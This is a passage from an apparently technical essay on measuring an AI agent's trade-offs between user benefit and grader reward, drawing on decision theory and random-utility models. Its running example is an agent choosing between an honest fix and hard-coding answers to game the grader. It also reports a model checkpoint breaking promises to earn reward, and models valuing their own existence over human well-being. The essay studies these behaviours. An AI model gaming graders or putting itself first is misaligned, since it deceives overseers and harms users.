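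The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a test of additivity for gambles in 1965, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. Consider two coin flips:

- Together: heads gives high user benefit and a high grade, and tails gives low user benefit and a low grade.
- Apart: heads gives high user benefit and a low grade, and tails gives low user benefit and a high grade.

Both coin flips offer a 50% chance of high benefit and a 50% chance of a high grade. They differ only in whether the two high outcomes occur together. An additive agent's expected utility for each flip is ½[H(high) + H(low) + R(high) + R(low)], so the agent must be indifferent between them.

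The h·r agent prefers the first coin flip. With the numbers from the table, the first flip is worth (7.2 + 0.6)/2 = 3.9 and the second is worth (2.4 + 1.8)/2 = 2.1. An agent that maximises the expected value of log h + log r is indifferent, because it gets 0.32 from each. The two agents always make the same choice when the outcomes are certain, so we can only distinguish them by their choices between gambles.

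Fishburn also proved that an agent that is indifferent in all such cases has an additive utility. For two drives the proof is short. Indifference between the two coin flips means that

u(h, r) + u(h₀, r₀) = u(h, r₀) + u(h₀, r).

If we treat (h₀, r₀) as a fixed baseline with a utility of zero, then u(h, r) = u(h, r₀) + u(h₀, r). Utility is therefore the sum of a term that depends only on user benefit and a term that depends only on the grade.

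Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who made the test a standard tool of decision analysis, give a shortcut. It applies if the agent's choices among gambles on either drive don't depend on the fixed level of the other. The utility then has the form

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + k·u1·u2, plus a constant,

and a single pair of coin flips is enough to tell whether k is zero. A positive k means the agent likes good outcomes to come together. A negative k means it would rather be sure of getting at least one. If we rescale h and r in the example to run from 0 to 1, the product becomes 0.6 + 1.8·u1 + 1.2·u2 + 3.6·u1·u2. Half of 3.6 is 1.8, exactly the gap between the two coin flips.

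The modeller could offer a coding agent a choice between two graders, one that gives high grades when the user benefits and one that gives high grades when the user doesn't. If the chances of a high grade and of a benefit to the user are the same under both, an agent with an additive utility over high grades and user benefit has no preference between them. If the agent prefers the first grader, the model needs an interaction term or another drive, such as one for accurate grading.

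The original coding example implicitly relied on this kind of additivity. It included only the agent's expected grade, regardless of whether high grades would occur in the same cases as benefits to the user. This is valid only if the utility is additive under uncertainty and the reward term is linear in the grade.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that seems to make addition unavoidable. He meant it as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. His theorem concerned a society and its members, but Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists other wholes and parts to which it might apply, including an AI agent acting for a group of people and a person weighing several moral theories. Applied to a system and its drives, the theorem has three premises:

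1. Each drive ranks gambles in line with expected utility theory.
2. The system as a whole also ranks gambles in line with expected utility theory.
3. If two gambles are equally good on every drive, the system is indifferent between them.

The first two premises require the ranking to satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others doesn't change which is better. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that even a tiny chance of them would outweigh everything else. The third premise is a version of the Pareto principle. Together, these premises imply that the system's utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the drives' utilities.

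Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof about dividing fruit between two people also applies to a coding agent. Its two drives, user benefit and grade, each have a utility from 0 to 1, and an honest fix scores 0.8 on user benefit and 0.6 on grade. The system gives 0 to the outcome that is worst on both drives and 1 to the outcome that is best on both.

The first of two coin flips gives either the honest fix or the outcome that is worst on both drives. The second gives either a user benefit of 0.8 with the worst grade, or the worst user benefit with a grade of 0.6. The two coin flips offer the same odds on each drive, so by premise 3 the system is indifferent between them.

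Next, take the outcome with a user benefit of 0.8 and the worst grade. On the benefit drive, it is as good as an 80% chance of the best benefit, and the grade is the same either way. So if the system gives a utility of w to the best benefit with the worst grade, it must give 0.8w to this outcome. Similarly, if it gives v to the best grade with the worst benefit, it must give 0.6v to a grade of 0.6 with the worst benefit.

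The two coin flips have equal expected utility, so half the utility of the honest fix equals half of 0.8w + 0.6v. The utility of the honest fix is therefore the weighted sum 0.8w + 0.6v, which is 0.72 when w = 0.6 and v = 0.4.

Premise 3 alone doesn't make the weights positive. As Hänni points out, a system whose utility was minus the sum of its parts' utilities would satisfy it too. To rule this out, the modeller must also assume that the system never prefers a gamble that is worse on some drive and better on none.

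The proof also assumes that levels of the drives combine freely. Harsanyi did not state this assumption, and *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* gives a proof that doesn't need it. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the weights may not be unique without free combination. If the grade always equals the share of tests passed, weights of 5 on tests and 10 on the grade predict the same choices as weights of 15 and 0.

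### Does the argument work for drives?

The theorem is valid, so any doubt must be about its premises. Premise 1 assigns each drive a full set of preferences over gambles, but a drive is only a tendency in behaviour. A rule against lying, for example, may not settle how large a risk of misleading someone is acceptable. Hänni has a similar worry that a moral theory built on duties may not amount to a rational ranking of possible worlds.

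The first two premises can also hold when the drives rely on different beliefs, but premise 3 may then conflict with them. If an agent helps users as though there were an 80% chance that somebody will review its code, but pursues grades as though the chance were 20%, premise 3 requires the whole system to treat a review as 80% likely in gambles that affect only user benefit and 20% likely in gambles that affect only the grade. Expected utility theory requires a single probability, so the premises contradict each other unless one of the drives has no weight. The modeller would need evidence that the network acts on the same beliefs in both kinds of gamble, even though it is natural to assume that one network has one set of beliefs.

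Premise 3 is also much harder to justify for drives than for people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto principle as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that only what is good for individuals matters morally. Some philosophers still reject the principle when outcomes are uncertain, though they accept it when outcomes are certain. For drives, there is no moral reason to accept it. The first step of the proof is Fishburn's coin-flip indifference, so any reason to doubt that a system would pass that test is also a reason to doubt premise 3. Hänni expects some wholes to have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any part, and thinks this is likely if we divide a human mind into subagents.

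Harsanyi's theorem is more useful here as a test of the weighted-sum model. Hänni's proof shows that if the system's utility is not a weighted sum of the listed drives plus a constant, some pair of gambles is equally good on every listed drive but not equally good for the system. A modeller who finds such a pair knows that the list is missing a drive or the drives interact.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the utility function of a future "friendly" AI. It recommends that a designer tempted to add a term for equality should trust the axioms over that intuition. This may be reasonable advice for choosing a utility function, but a modeller is describing a system that already exists. If the system reliably prefers outcomes that leave no drive badly neglected, and its choices between gambles show that the drives really do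 interact, the modeller has to give up the additive model.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also known as lexical priority, an agent compares options on one drive first and uses the others only to break ties. An agent that gave strict priority to user benefit would reject any gain in its grade, however large, that left the user even slightly worse off.

Such an agent passes the tests described so far. It satisfies preferential independence and double cancellation, and it is indifferent between the two coin flips because they have the same expected user benefit and the same expected grade. But if user benefit varies continuously, no additive utility function fits its choices.

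To see why, let G be the difference between the reward terms for the best and worst grades. Any increase in user benefit must add more than G to the total, since the agent would accept the increase even if its grade fell from best to worst. If the scale of user benefit is divided into 1,000 steps, each step adds more than G, so the whole scale adds more than 1,000G. The scale can be divided into any number of steps, so the benefit term would have to be larger than every multiple of G, which is impossible for a finite number.

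This agent violates the Archimedean condition, which requires that any positive difference, repeated enough times, add up to more than any other difference. Under strict priority, no number of improvements in the grade adds up to even the smallest improvement for the user.

The continuity axiom fails for the same reason. Take three outcomes: A has a user benefit of 8 and the best grade, B has a benefit of 8 and the worst grade, and C has a benefit of 7 and the best grade. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. According to the axiom, some gamble between A and C must be better than B if the chance of C is small enough. But any chance of C brings the expected benefit below 8, so the agent always prefers B.

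If user benefit comes only in whole points, a weighted sum can reproduce strict priority for user benefit over the grade when outcomes are certain. If the grade runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1, a weight of 2 on user benefit is enough, because one point of benefit then outweighs the largest possible change in grade.

An agent that weighs user benefit against its grade responds differently to gambles than one that gives user benefit strict priority. Suppose an agent can raise its grade from 0 to 1 by accepting a probability p of reducing user benefit by one point. An agent that weights user benefit twice as heavily as its grade accepts if p is below 50%, and one that weights it 1,000 times as heavily accepts if p is below 0.1%. The strict-priority agent never accepts. If a real system still refuses when p is 0.1%, the modeller learns only that the weight on user benefit is at least 1,000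 times the weight on the grade. Refusals at smaller probabilities would raise that bound, but no finite number of them could show that the priority is strict.

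## Putting the drives in common units

User benefit is measured in points, test results as the share of tests passed, and the grader's verdict as a score from 0 to 1. Even if an agent's choices pass every test of additivity, adding these quantities requires exchange rates between them, which the modeller can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent will give up 0.1 of its score for one more point of user benefit, but no more than 0.1, the two amounts are worth the same to it. The modeller can then express user benefit in units of the grader's score, or the reverse.

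### How choices fix the exchange rates

An exchange rate is the amount of what one drive seeks that an agent gives up for one unit of what another drive seeks. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to the measurement theory behind decisions with several criteria, shows how to build a whole scale from such trades. It compares the procedure to measuring a rod by laying short sticks of equal length end to end.

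Suppose an agent has a weight of 1 on user benefit and 10 on its grade, but the modeller doesn't know this. The modeller picks a baseline, say a user benefit of 2 and a grade of 0.20, and uses the rise in grade from 0.20 to 0.40 as the measuring stick. The next step is to find a user benefit that is worth exactly as much as that rise. For this agent,

(benefit 4, grade 0.20) is as good as (benefit 2, grade 0.40).

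If H is the term for user benefit and R is the term for the grade, additivity gives H(4) + R(0.20) = H(2) + R(0.40), so

H(4) − H(2) = R(0.40) − R(0.20).

The step from 2 to 4 in user benefit is therefore one stick long. The modeller then finds that (6, 0.20) is as good as (4, 0.40), so the step from 4 to 6 is the same length. After marking off user benefit in equal steps, which are finer if the stick is shorter, the modeller can use one of those steps to mark off equal steps in the grade.

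The marks need not be evenly spaced. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant choosing an office will accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rises from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, the share must rise to 88% to justify the same five minutes. The 8 percentage points above 70 are worth as much as the next 10, so the term for clients flattens as the share grows. If a coding agent's marks for user benefit fell at 2, 4, 7 and 11, the modeller would need to put user benefit on a curved score before giving it a single weight.

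Only the baseline and the stick were arbitrary. Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem that makes this precise. If an additive utility exists and the levels of the drives are fine enough, any two sets of terms that reproduce the agent's ranking are related by

new H = α·H + β₁ and new R = α·R + β₂,

where α is positive. Each term can shift by its own constant, because a shift adds the same amount to every option. But α must be the same for every term. Doubling all the terms doubles every lead and leaves the choices alone, while doubling one of them changes an exchange rate. For example, the coding agent switches from the honest fix to the hard-coded answers if only its reward weight doubles, from 10 to 20.

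The theorem extends to three or more drives and has a testable consequence. If one point of user benefit is worth both 0.1 of a grade and 20% of the tests, then 20% of the tests must be worth 0.1 of a grade. If the agent instead demands 0.3 of a grade for failing another 20% of the tests, the three drives have no common unit, even if the agent is consistent about each pair.

When a drive has only a few levels, exact matches are rare and the exchange rate may be determined only within limits. Here is a ranking of six outcomes with the same structure as one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst):

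| | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|
| Full user benefit | 1 | 3 |
| Some user benefit | 2 | 5 |
| No user benefit | 4 | 6 |

Let the values of no, some and full user benefit be 0, s and 1, and let g be the extra value of a high grade over a low one. The agent prefers some benefit with a high grade to full benefit with a low grade, so s + g > 1. It prefers no benefit with a high grade to some benefit with a low grade, so g > s. Together these imply that g > 0.5. The agent also prefers full benefit with a low grade to no benefit with a high grade, so g < 1. Any g between 0.5 and 1 fits these choices for some value of s, so the choices show only that the better grade is worth between half and all of the full user benefit.

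Bouyssou and Pirlot note that analysts rarely use the stick procedure. It depends on judgements of exact indifference, often about imaginary options, and an error in the first mark carries over into the later ones. The procedure matters here because it produces a common unit without needing one at the start.

### What a larger weight means

If the modeller scores user benefit from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, its weight falls from 1 to 0.1 and the predictions stay the same. But the weight on reward, which was 10 times the weight on user benefit, is now 100 times as large. If the modeller also expresses the grader's score as a percentage, the weight on reward falls to 0.1 and the two weights are equal. The agent is the same in every case, so the statement that reward has the larger weight is uninformative unless the units are given. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "common but critical mistake"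 to set weights by asking which attribute is more important.

We can still ask which of two specific changes matters more to the agent. This agent would rather raise its grade from 0 to 1 (worth 10 points) than raise user benefit from 0 to 9 (worth 9 points). But it would rather raise user benefit from 2 to 8 (worth 6 points) than raise its grade from 0.60 to 0.95 (worth 3.5 points). Both preferences stay the same whatever units we use.

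### Normalising by range

A modeller who hasn't measured exchange rates between the drives might remove the units by range normalisation, which gives the worst available option on each drive a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. The modeller then adds the scores with equal weights, as if the distance from worst to best were worth the same on every drive.

Among its original three options, the coding agent still chooses the honest fix (A), which scores 2.23 against 2.00 for the hard-coded answers (B). We then add a fourth option, D, which deletes the user's program. It has a user benefit of −20, passes no tests and earns a grader score of 0.20. No agent with positive weights would choose D, because it is no better than asking for clarification (C) on any drive and far worse for the user.

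| Option | User benefit, without D | User benefit, with D | Tests | Grader score | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest partial fix | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| B: hard-coded answers | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.79 |
| C: ask for clarification | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| D: delete the program | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |

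B now wins by 2.79 to 2.23, so adding D has changed the predicted choice between A and B without changing either option. Hard-coding is 6 points worse for the user than the honest fix. That gap was the entire range of user benefit before D was added. With D included, the range is 28 points, so the 6-point gap counts for only 0.21.

In a true weighted sum, the totals for A and B don't depend on D. Here they do, because the weights stay equal when D changes the ranges. Dividing a score by its range leaves the totals unchanged if the modeller multiplies the score's weight by the same range. The original weights of 1, 5 and 10 then become 6, 5 and 7.5 without D, and 28, 5 and 7.5 with it. A leads B by one point in both cases, as it did in the original example. But the modeller needs the original weights to make this correction, and the shortcut was supposed to make them unnecessary.

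The choice of scale affects any comparison of fitted weights. This includes the comparisons in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) between models' concern for their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

### Normalising by variance

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with units. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true might want to average the theories' verdicts, giving more weight to the more probable theories. But a theory that counts happiness and a theory that forbids lying have no obvious common unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare several statistical methods for constructing one in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

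They reject range normalisation because it favours theories that sort almost every act into two classes. Their example is Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is on the first. Under this method, Sophie should therefore tell the murderer the truth, even if her confidence in the absolute theory were only 0.000001%.

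The same distortion would affect an AI's drives. Suppose honesty is scored 0 or −1, while user benefit usually lies between 0 and 10 but could range from −1,000 to 1,000 in rare disasters and triumphs. If the modeller normalises each score by its full range and weights the two equally, the model predicts, without any evidence about the agent's honesty, that the agent will never lie to give a user 10 points of benefit, or even 1,900.

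MacAskill and his co-authors recommend dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that every theory has the same variance. This is meant to give equally probable theories an "equal say" in decisions. They offer two arguments for equalising variance in particular.

One argument for equalizing standard deviations is geometric. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on any choice, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its scores are from uniform. The user-benefit scores 8, 2 and 6 can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The nearest uniform point has all three coordinates at the mean, 5.33, and the distance to it is √3 times the standard deviation. For a given number of options, theories therefore have equal influence by this measure when their scores have equal standard deviations.

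The other argument is based on voting power. A theory's voting power is how much the resulting decisions improve, by that theory's own standards, when its probability increases by a tiny amount. MacAskill and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about which decisions and rival theories are likely, only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory.

Both arguments depend on what counts as influence. If distance in the geometric argument means the largest difference on any single option, the result is range normalisation again. If voting power measures only how often a theory changes the decision, and not how much the change matters according to that theory, the right method equalises the average difference between pairs of options. The authors prefer variance because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument, but they call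 their conclusion tentative.

Under variance normalisation, as under range normalisation, adding option D reverses the coding agent's ranking of A and B. With equal weights, A leads B by 0.55 standard deviations among the original three options, but B leads A by 1.27 once D is added. D is disastrous for the user and raises the standard deviation of user benefit from about 2.5 to 11.2, so A's 6-point advantage in user benefit again counts for less.

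MacAskill and colleagues favour a "broad" version of the method, which normalises over all the decisions someone might face. They reject the "narrow" version used above, which normalises each set of options separately. The broad version is much less sensitive to one extra option. Suppose a record of 1,000 options has user benefits between 2 and 8, with a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Adding an option at −20 raises the standard deviation only to about 2.6, though the range rises from 6 to 28.

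They also prove that every narrow method can produce circular choices. In terms of drives, suppose an agent's drives for user benefit, tests and reward have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after normalisation, and three options score as follows:

| Option | User benefit | Tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A narrow method renormalises each drive's scores for the options available, so with only two options, each drive's whole weight goes to the one it favours. Y then beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, so the preferences form a cycle. With fixed weights on the scores in the table, the totals are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, and no cycle is possible. A model that renormalises for every set of options is therefore not a weighted-sum model, because its exchange rates between drives change with the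 options.

The broad version is also hard to apply because it requires a list of possible options and a probability for each. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people will often have little idea where a given option falls in that distribution. For an AI system, the modeller would have to choose between the tasks it was trained on and the tasks it performs now. If user benefit varied little in training but varies a lot in deployment, dividing by the training spread makes helpfulness look much more powerful than dividing by the deployment spread.

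In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same project, one of the collaborators writes that in a certain sense the search for a principled method failed. The post reports that no normalisation can be independent of irrelevant alternatives if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory dictate every choice. So the problem that D exposed can also arise with normalisations that don't use ranges or variances.

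MacAskill and colleagues discuss an objection to giving theories equal say, and it is even more serious for drives. A theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can, so if most decisions are unimportant according to a theory, perhaps we should represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they still find it useful as a rule for deciding under uncertainty, because it stops an improbable theory with enormous stakes from controlling every decision. Someone modelling an AI system is trying to find out how strongly each drive influences it, not to give it a rule to follow. Training may have produced an agent in which reward almost always prevails over helpfulness, and a method that assumes the drives have equal influence would hide this.

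Once the modeller knows the exchange rates, multiplying each weight by its drive's standard deviation shows how much that drive typically separates the options. For the coding agent's original three options, the results are 2.5 for user benefit, 2.1 for tests and 3.1 for reward, so the reward term varies the most. These figures depend on the options as well as the agent, and options with larger stakes for the user would give different figures.

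### Drives that never conflicted in training

The exchange rate between two drives comes from cases where they conflict. If every option that was better for the user also earned a higher grade in training, an agent with a weight of 1 on user benefit and 10 on reward made the same choices as agents whose weight on reward was 100 or 0.01. The modeller can't use the training record to tell these agents apart, and training didn't favour any of them, since they all earned the same reward.

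Observing a few conflicts narrows the range of possible weights on reward. Suppose the weight on user benefit is 1 and the options in each choice pass the same share of tests. If the agent accepts a grade that is 0.1 lower to gain 3 points of user benefit, its weight on reward must be below 30. If it gives up one point of user benefit to raise its grade by 0.2, the weight must be above 5. The original choice between the honest fix and the hard-coded answers depends on whether the weight is above 12.9. Weights on both sides of that figure fit the two observed choices, so the model can't predict which option the agent will choose.

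As in the test of additivity, a computer can search for weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that if any solution exists, there are usually infinitely many, and that the one the software returns has no special status. A modeller who reports only that solution could therefore present an arbitrary exchange rate as a finding. It is better to calculate the highest and lowest weights that fit the choices and check whether they give the same predictions.

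A third drive can sometimes supply the missing exchange rate. User benefit and reward may never have conflicted, but each may have conflicted with passing tests. If the agent treats one point of user benefit as worth 20% of the tests, and 20% of the tests as worth 0.1 of a grade, the model predicts that the agent will trade one point of user benefit for 0.1 of a grade. This prediction assumes that passing tests has the same value to the agent in both kinds of conflict.

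The agent might have a definite exchange rate between its drives that the modeller hasn't discovered, or it might have no definite rate. For example, a model might learn to comfort distressed users in conversation and to pass tests in coding tasks, with no overlap between the two. If a distressed user later asks it to stop fixing a failing test and talk, its response could depend on accidents such as the wording of the request, because training never adjusted how much comfort is worth a passing test.

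To test whether the agent has a stable exchange rate between two drives, the modeller can offer the same trade many times with different wording and amounts. If the rate stays roughly the same, the agent has a measurable weight, even though training never set it deliberately. If the rate changes with the wording and no plausible drive depends on that difference, a single number would misdescribe the agent. A measured rate may also change once further training includes such conflicts, because that training can push the rate toward whatever earns more reward.

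### When a small improvement doesn't break the tie

An agent may also lack a settled preference between two options because it can't weigh one against the other. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The usual argument that options are incommensurable, rather than equally good, is the small-improvement argument.

Suppose an agent has no preference between repair X, which is very good for the user, and repair Y, which earns a very good grade. Let X+ be X with a small improvement, such as a clear explanation for the user. The agent definitely prefers X+ to X. If it considered X and Y equally good, it would also prefer X+ to Y. If it still has no preference between X+ and Y, then it considers neither X nor Y better, but doesn't consider them equally good. No weighted sum can represent this, because U(X) = U(Y) and U(X+) > U(X) imply that U(X+) > U(Y).

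One way to model such an agent is with a range of exchange rates. Suppose its weight on reward ranges from 8 to 18, and it prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher at every weight in the range. If the honest fix is improved by b points of user benefit, its lead over hard-coding is 4.5 + b − 0.35r, where r is the weight on reward. The agent therefore prefers the honest fix only if b is more than 1.8, and hard-coding only if b is less than −1.7. Between those limits it has no preference, so improving the honest fix by half a point still leaves it without one.

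A language model produces an answer whether or not it has a preference. The modeller sees only how often it picks each option, and a 50% share might mean indifference, noise or incommensurability. Comparing X with X+, an improved version of X, helps to distinguish these because it shows how reliably the model detects the improvement.

Suppose the agent picks X over Y 50% of the time and X+ over X 95% of the time. In a random-utility model, an agent picks an option more often the further its utility exceeds the alternative's. If every comparison is equally noisy, the 50% split implies that X and Y have equal utility, so the agent should also pick X+ over Y 95% of the time. Picking X+ over Y only about 50% of the time would contradict this equal-noise model.

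It wouldn't yet establish incommensurability. Comparing X+ with X is easy because they differ in only one respect, but the agent may be much less precise when options differ on several drives. In that case, its preference for X+ over Y would start weak and strengthen steadily as the improvement grew.

Another possibility is that the agent ignores utility differences below some threshold. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention the well-known example of a row of coffee cups, each with imperceptibly more sugar than the one before. A drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but can easily tell the first from the last. If Y is better than X by less than the threshold, one noticeable improvement to X may leave X+ too close to Y for the agent to prefer either. After two noticeable improvements, the agent must prefer the improved X, because its utility has risen by more than twice the threshold and Y started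 less than one threshold ahead.

| Explanation for the 50% share | X+ against Y | X after two such improvements, against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal utility, same noise in every comparison | 95% | Over 99% |
| Equal utility, more noise across drives | Somewhat above 50% | Higher again |
| Differences below a threshold ignored | May stay near 50% | Clear preference for improved X |
| Incommensurability | May stay near 50% | May still be near 50% |

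The figure of over 99% assumes the logistic, a common form of the random-utility model. If the drives are incommensurable, the choice share should stay near 50% over a range of improvements, with a clear preference on either side, whereas noise should produce a gradual slope. To distinguish the two, the modeller needs to test several sizes of improvement, with many repetitions. With 400 independent choices, a 50% share has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 60% but not reliably from 53%. If comparisons between drives are very noisy, the slope could still look flat in a small experiment.

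The order of the options also needs checking, because language models' choices can vary with it, as Abels and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option when it can't decide will choose each option 50% of the time. The modeller can detect this by looking at the two orders separately, but still needs the small improvements to find out why the model couldn't decide.

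MacAskill and colleagues speculate that variance normalisation could help a government choose between incommensurable goods, such as people's wellbeing and the environment. That might be a reasonable way to reach a decision, but applying it to an AI system that has no preference between such goods would assign it an exchange rate that its choices don't support.

### Does the brain use a common currency?

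Neuroscientists also dispute whether brains convert different rewards into one internal quantity. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies of people choosing among rewards such as food and money. They found that activity in overlapping parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how much people valued each kind of reward. They argued that the brain represents these values on a common scale so it can compare them.

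Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). Brain activity that rises with value might reflect something correlated with it, such as attention. They also pointed out that an animal can learn directly which action to take in a situation, or rely on rules of thumb, without calculating a value for each option. On their view, the brain may not compute values in a common currency by default.

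The weighted-sum model describes only choices, so it could be right whether a system computes one quantity and uses it for every choice or has learned its responses directly. The difference affects how far we should expect exchange rates to carry over to new situations. Computing a single quantity would keep the rates consistent, whereas a system that learned its responses directly could make orderly trades in familiar conflicts but have nothing to keep the rates the same in unfamiliar ones. Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models adjusts their responses directly, so a modeller has to test whether their exchange rates are consistent.

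## Estimating the weights from a model's choices

A language model may choose differently when it faces the same pair of options again, which makes the exact indifference points of the measuring-stick procedure hard to find. Random-utility models use this variability as evidence. If an agent picks the honest fix over hard-coding in 73% of repeated trials, that share shows which option has higher utility and by how much.

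### From utility gaps to choice shares

A random-utility model adds a random error to each option's weighted sum and predicts that the agent picks the option with the higher result. The formula for the choice share depends on the kind of error. The most common version is the logit:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·[U(A) − U(B)]))

Here λ is choice precision, the inverse of noise. In the coding example, the honest fix scores 1.0 point higher than hard-coding, so the agent picks it 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 88% of the time when λ is 2. When λ is 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches the original rule of always choosing the option with the highest total.

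With more than two options, each option's share of choices is proportional to exp(λ·U). Asking for clarification scores 9.5 points lower than the honest fix, so at a precision of 1 the agent would ask about once in 18,000 choices. Under this formula, adding this third option doesn't change the odds of the honest fix against hard-coding.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an older form in which the errors follow a normal distribution. If A's utility has mean μA and standard deviation σA, and B's has μB and σB, then

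P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With both standard deviations at 1, a lead of 1.0 gives A a share of 76%. If B's standard deviation is 2, A's share falls to 67%. This form can therefore represent an option that the agent judges erratically, whereas the basic logit applies one precision to everything.

### Why choices reveal only ratios of weights

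Precision and utility enter the logit formula only as a product. An agent with weights of 1, 5 and 10 and a precision of 2 has the same choice probabilities as an agent with weights of 2, 10 and 20 and a precision of 1. No amount of choice data can distinguish the two agents, so the modeller has to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting precision to 1, setting one weight to 1 or requiring the weights to add up to 1.

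When a modeller compares two checkpoints of a system, a larger fitted weight doesn't necessarily mean that a drive has grown relative to the others. Suppose that, with precision set to 1, the fitted weights on user benefit, tests and reward are 0.5, 2.5 and 5 early in training and 1, 5 and 10 later. All three weights have doubled, so the agent's exchange rates between the drives are unchanged and its choices have only become more consistent. If the later weights were 0.5, 2.5 and 15, the weight on reward would have risen relative to the others.

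A change in precision also can't move a choice share across 50%, because it multiplies the utility gap without changing its sign. In the broken-promise test by Højmark and colleagues, when the model believed the grader rewarded completion, the early o3 checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time and the late checkpoint 87% of the time. If we treat the task as a choice between two options, greater precision alone would have pushed the 40% lower. So something else must have changed, such as the weights or the scores the model expected.

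### Fitting the weights and checking the predictions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Build pairs of options whose scores on the different drives vary independently.
2. Give the model each pair many times, in both orders and in fresh conversations.
3. Find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.
4. Use those weights to predict choices in situations that the fit did not include.

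To illustrate the third step, suppose the modeller doesn't know the coding agent's weights, sets precision to 1 and records the choices below. Each difference is the first option's score minus the second's, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first option's share to the second's.

| Pair | User benefit | Share of tests passed | Grade | Share choosing first option | Log-odds |
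|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | −0.1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 27% | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 88% | 2 |

In the logit model, the log-odds equal the weighted sum of the score differences. If the weights are a, b and c, then

2a − 0.1c = 1

a + 0.2b − 0.3c = −1

−0.2b + 0.3c = 2.

Adding the second and third equations gives a = 1. The first equation then gives c = 10, and the third gives b = 5.

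Shares measured from real choices are noisy. With 100 repetitions, if the true share is 73%, the measured share has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The modeller therefore needs many more pairs than weights and has to find the best overall fit instead of an exact solution.

Close choices are the most informative. If an agent picks the honest fix 100 times out of 100, the honest fix could be ahead by 6 points or by 60. The information one choice gives about the gap between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. A choice therefore gives about 25 times as much information when p is 50% as when it is 99%. A sensible design starts with a broad set of pairs and then concentrates on those near the agent's estimated point of indifference.

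For the fourth step, the modeller should hold back whole situations for testing. If some repetitions of a pair are used for fitting and others for testing, the model can score well by memorising the pair. Even a perfect model has limited accuracy when choices are noisy. If the agent picks the honest fix 73% of the time, the best possible guess is right 73% of the time. It is better to check whether the predicted probabilities match the observed shares than to rely on accuracy alone.

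### Utilities from stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a random-utility model to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a Thurstone model with a mean and a variance for each state.

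Larger models had more definite and consistent preferences. When the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes, the probability of circular preferences was below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also revealed priorities that developers would not want. In some cases, a model valued its own existence more than human well-being.

These results support the assumption, which any utility model needs, that a model's choices follow a consistent ranking. They don't show that the utility is a sum, because the Thurstone model gives each outcome a single number and doesn't divide it into terms. To get drives and weights, a modeller would have to score all the outcomes on each drive and test whether a weighted sum of those scores reproduces the fitted utilities.

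The modeller can get exchange rates more directly by including different quantities of the same thing among the options and fitting a curve through their utilities. Suppose the utility of helping N users is 2·log N, and the utility of passing M tests is log M. Helping 3 users is then worth as much as passing 9 tests, and helping 10 users as much as passing 100. The average rate rises from 3 tests per user to 10, so an exchange rate from curves like these applies only to the amounts it was calculated for.

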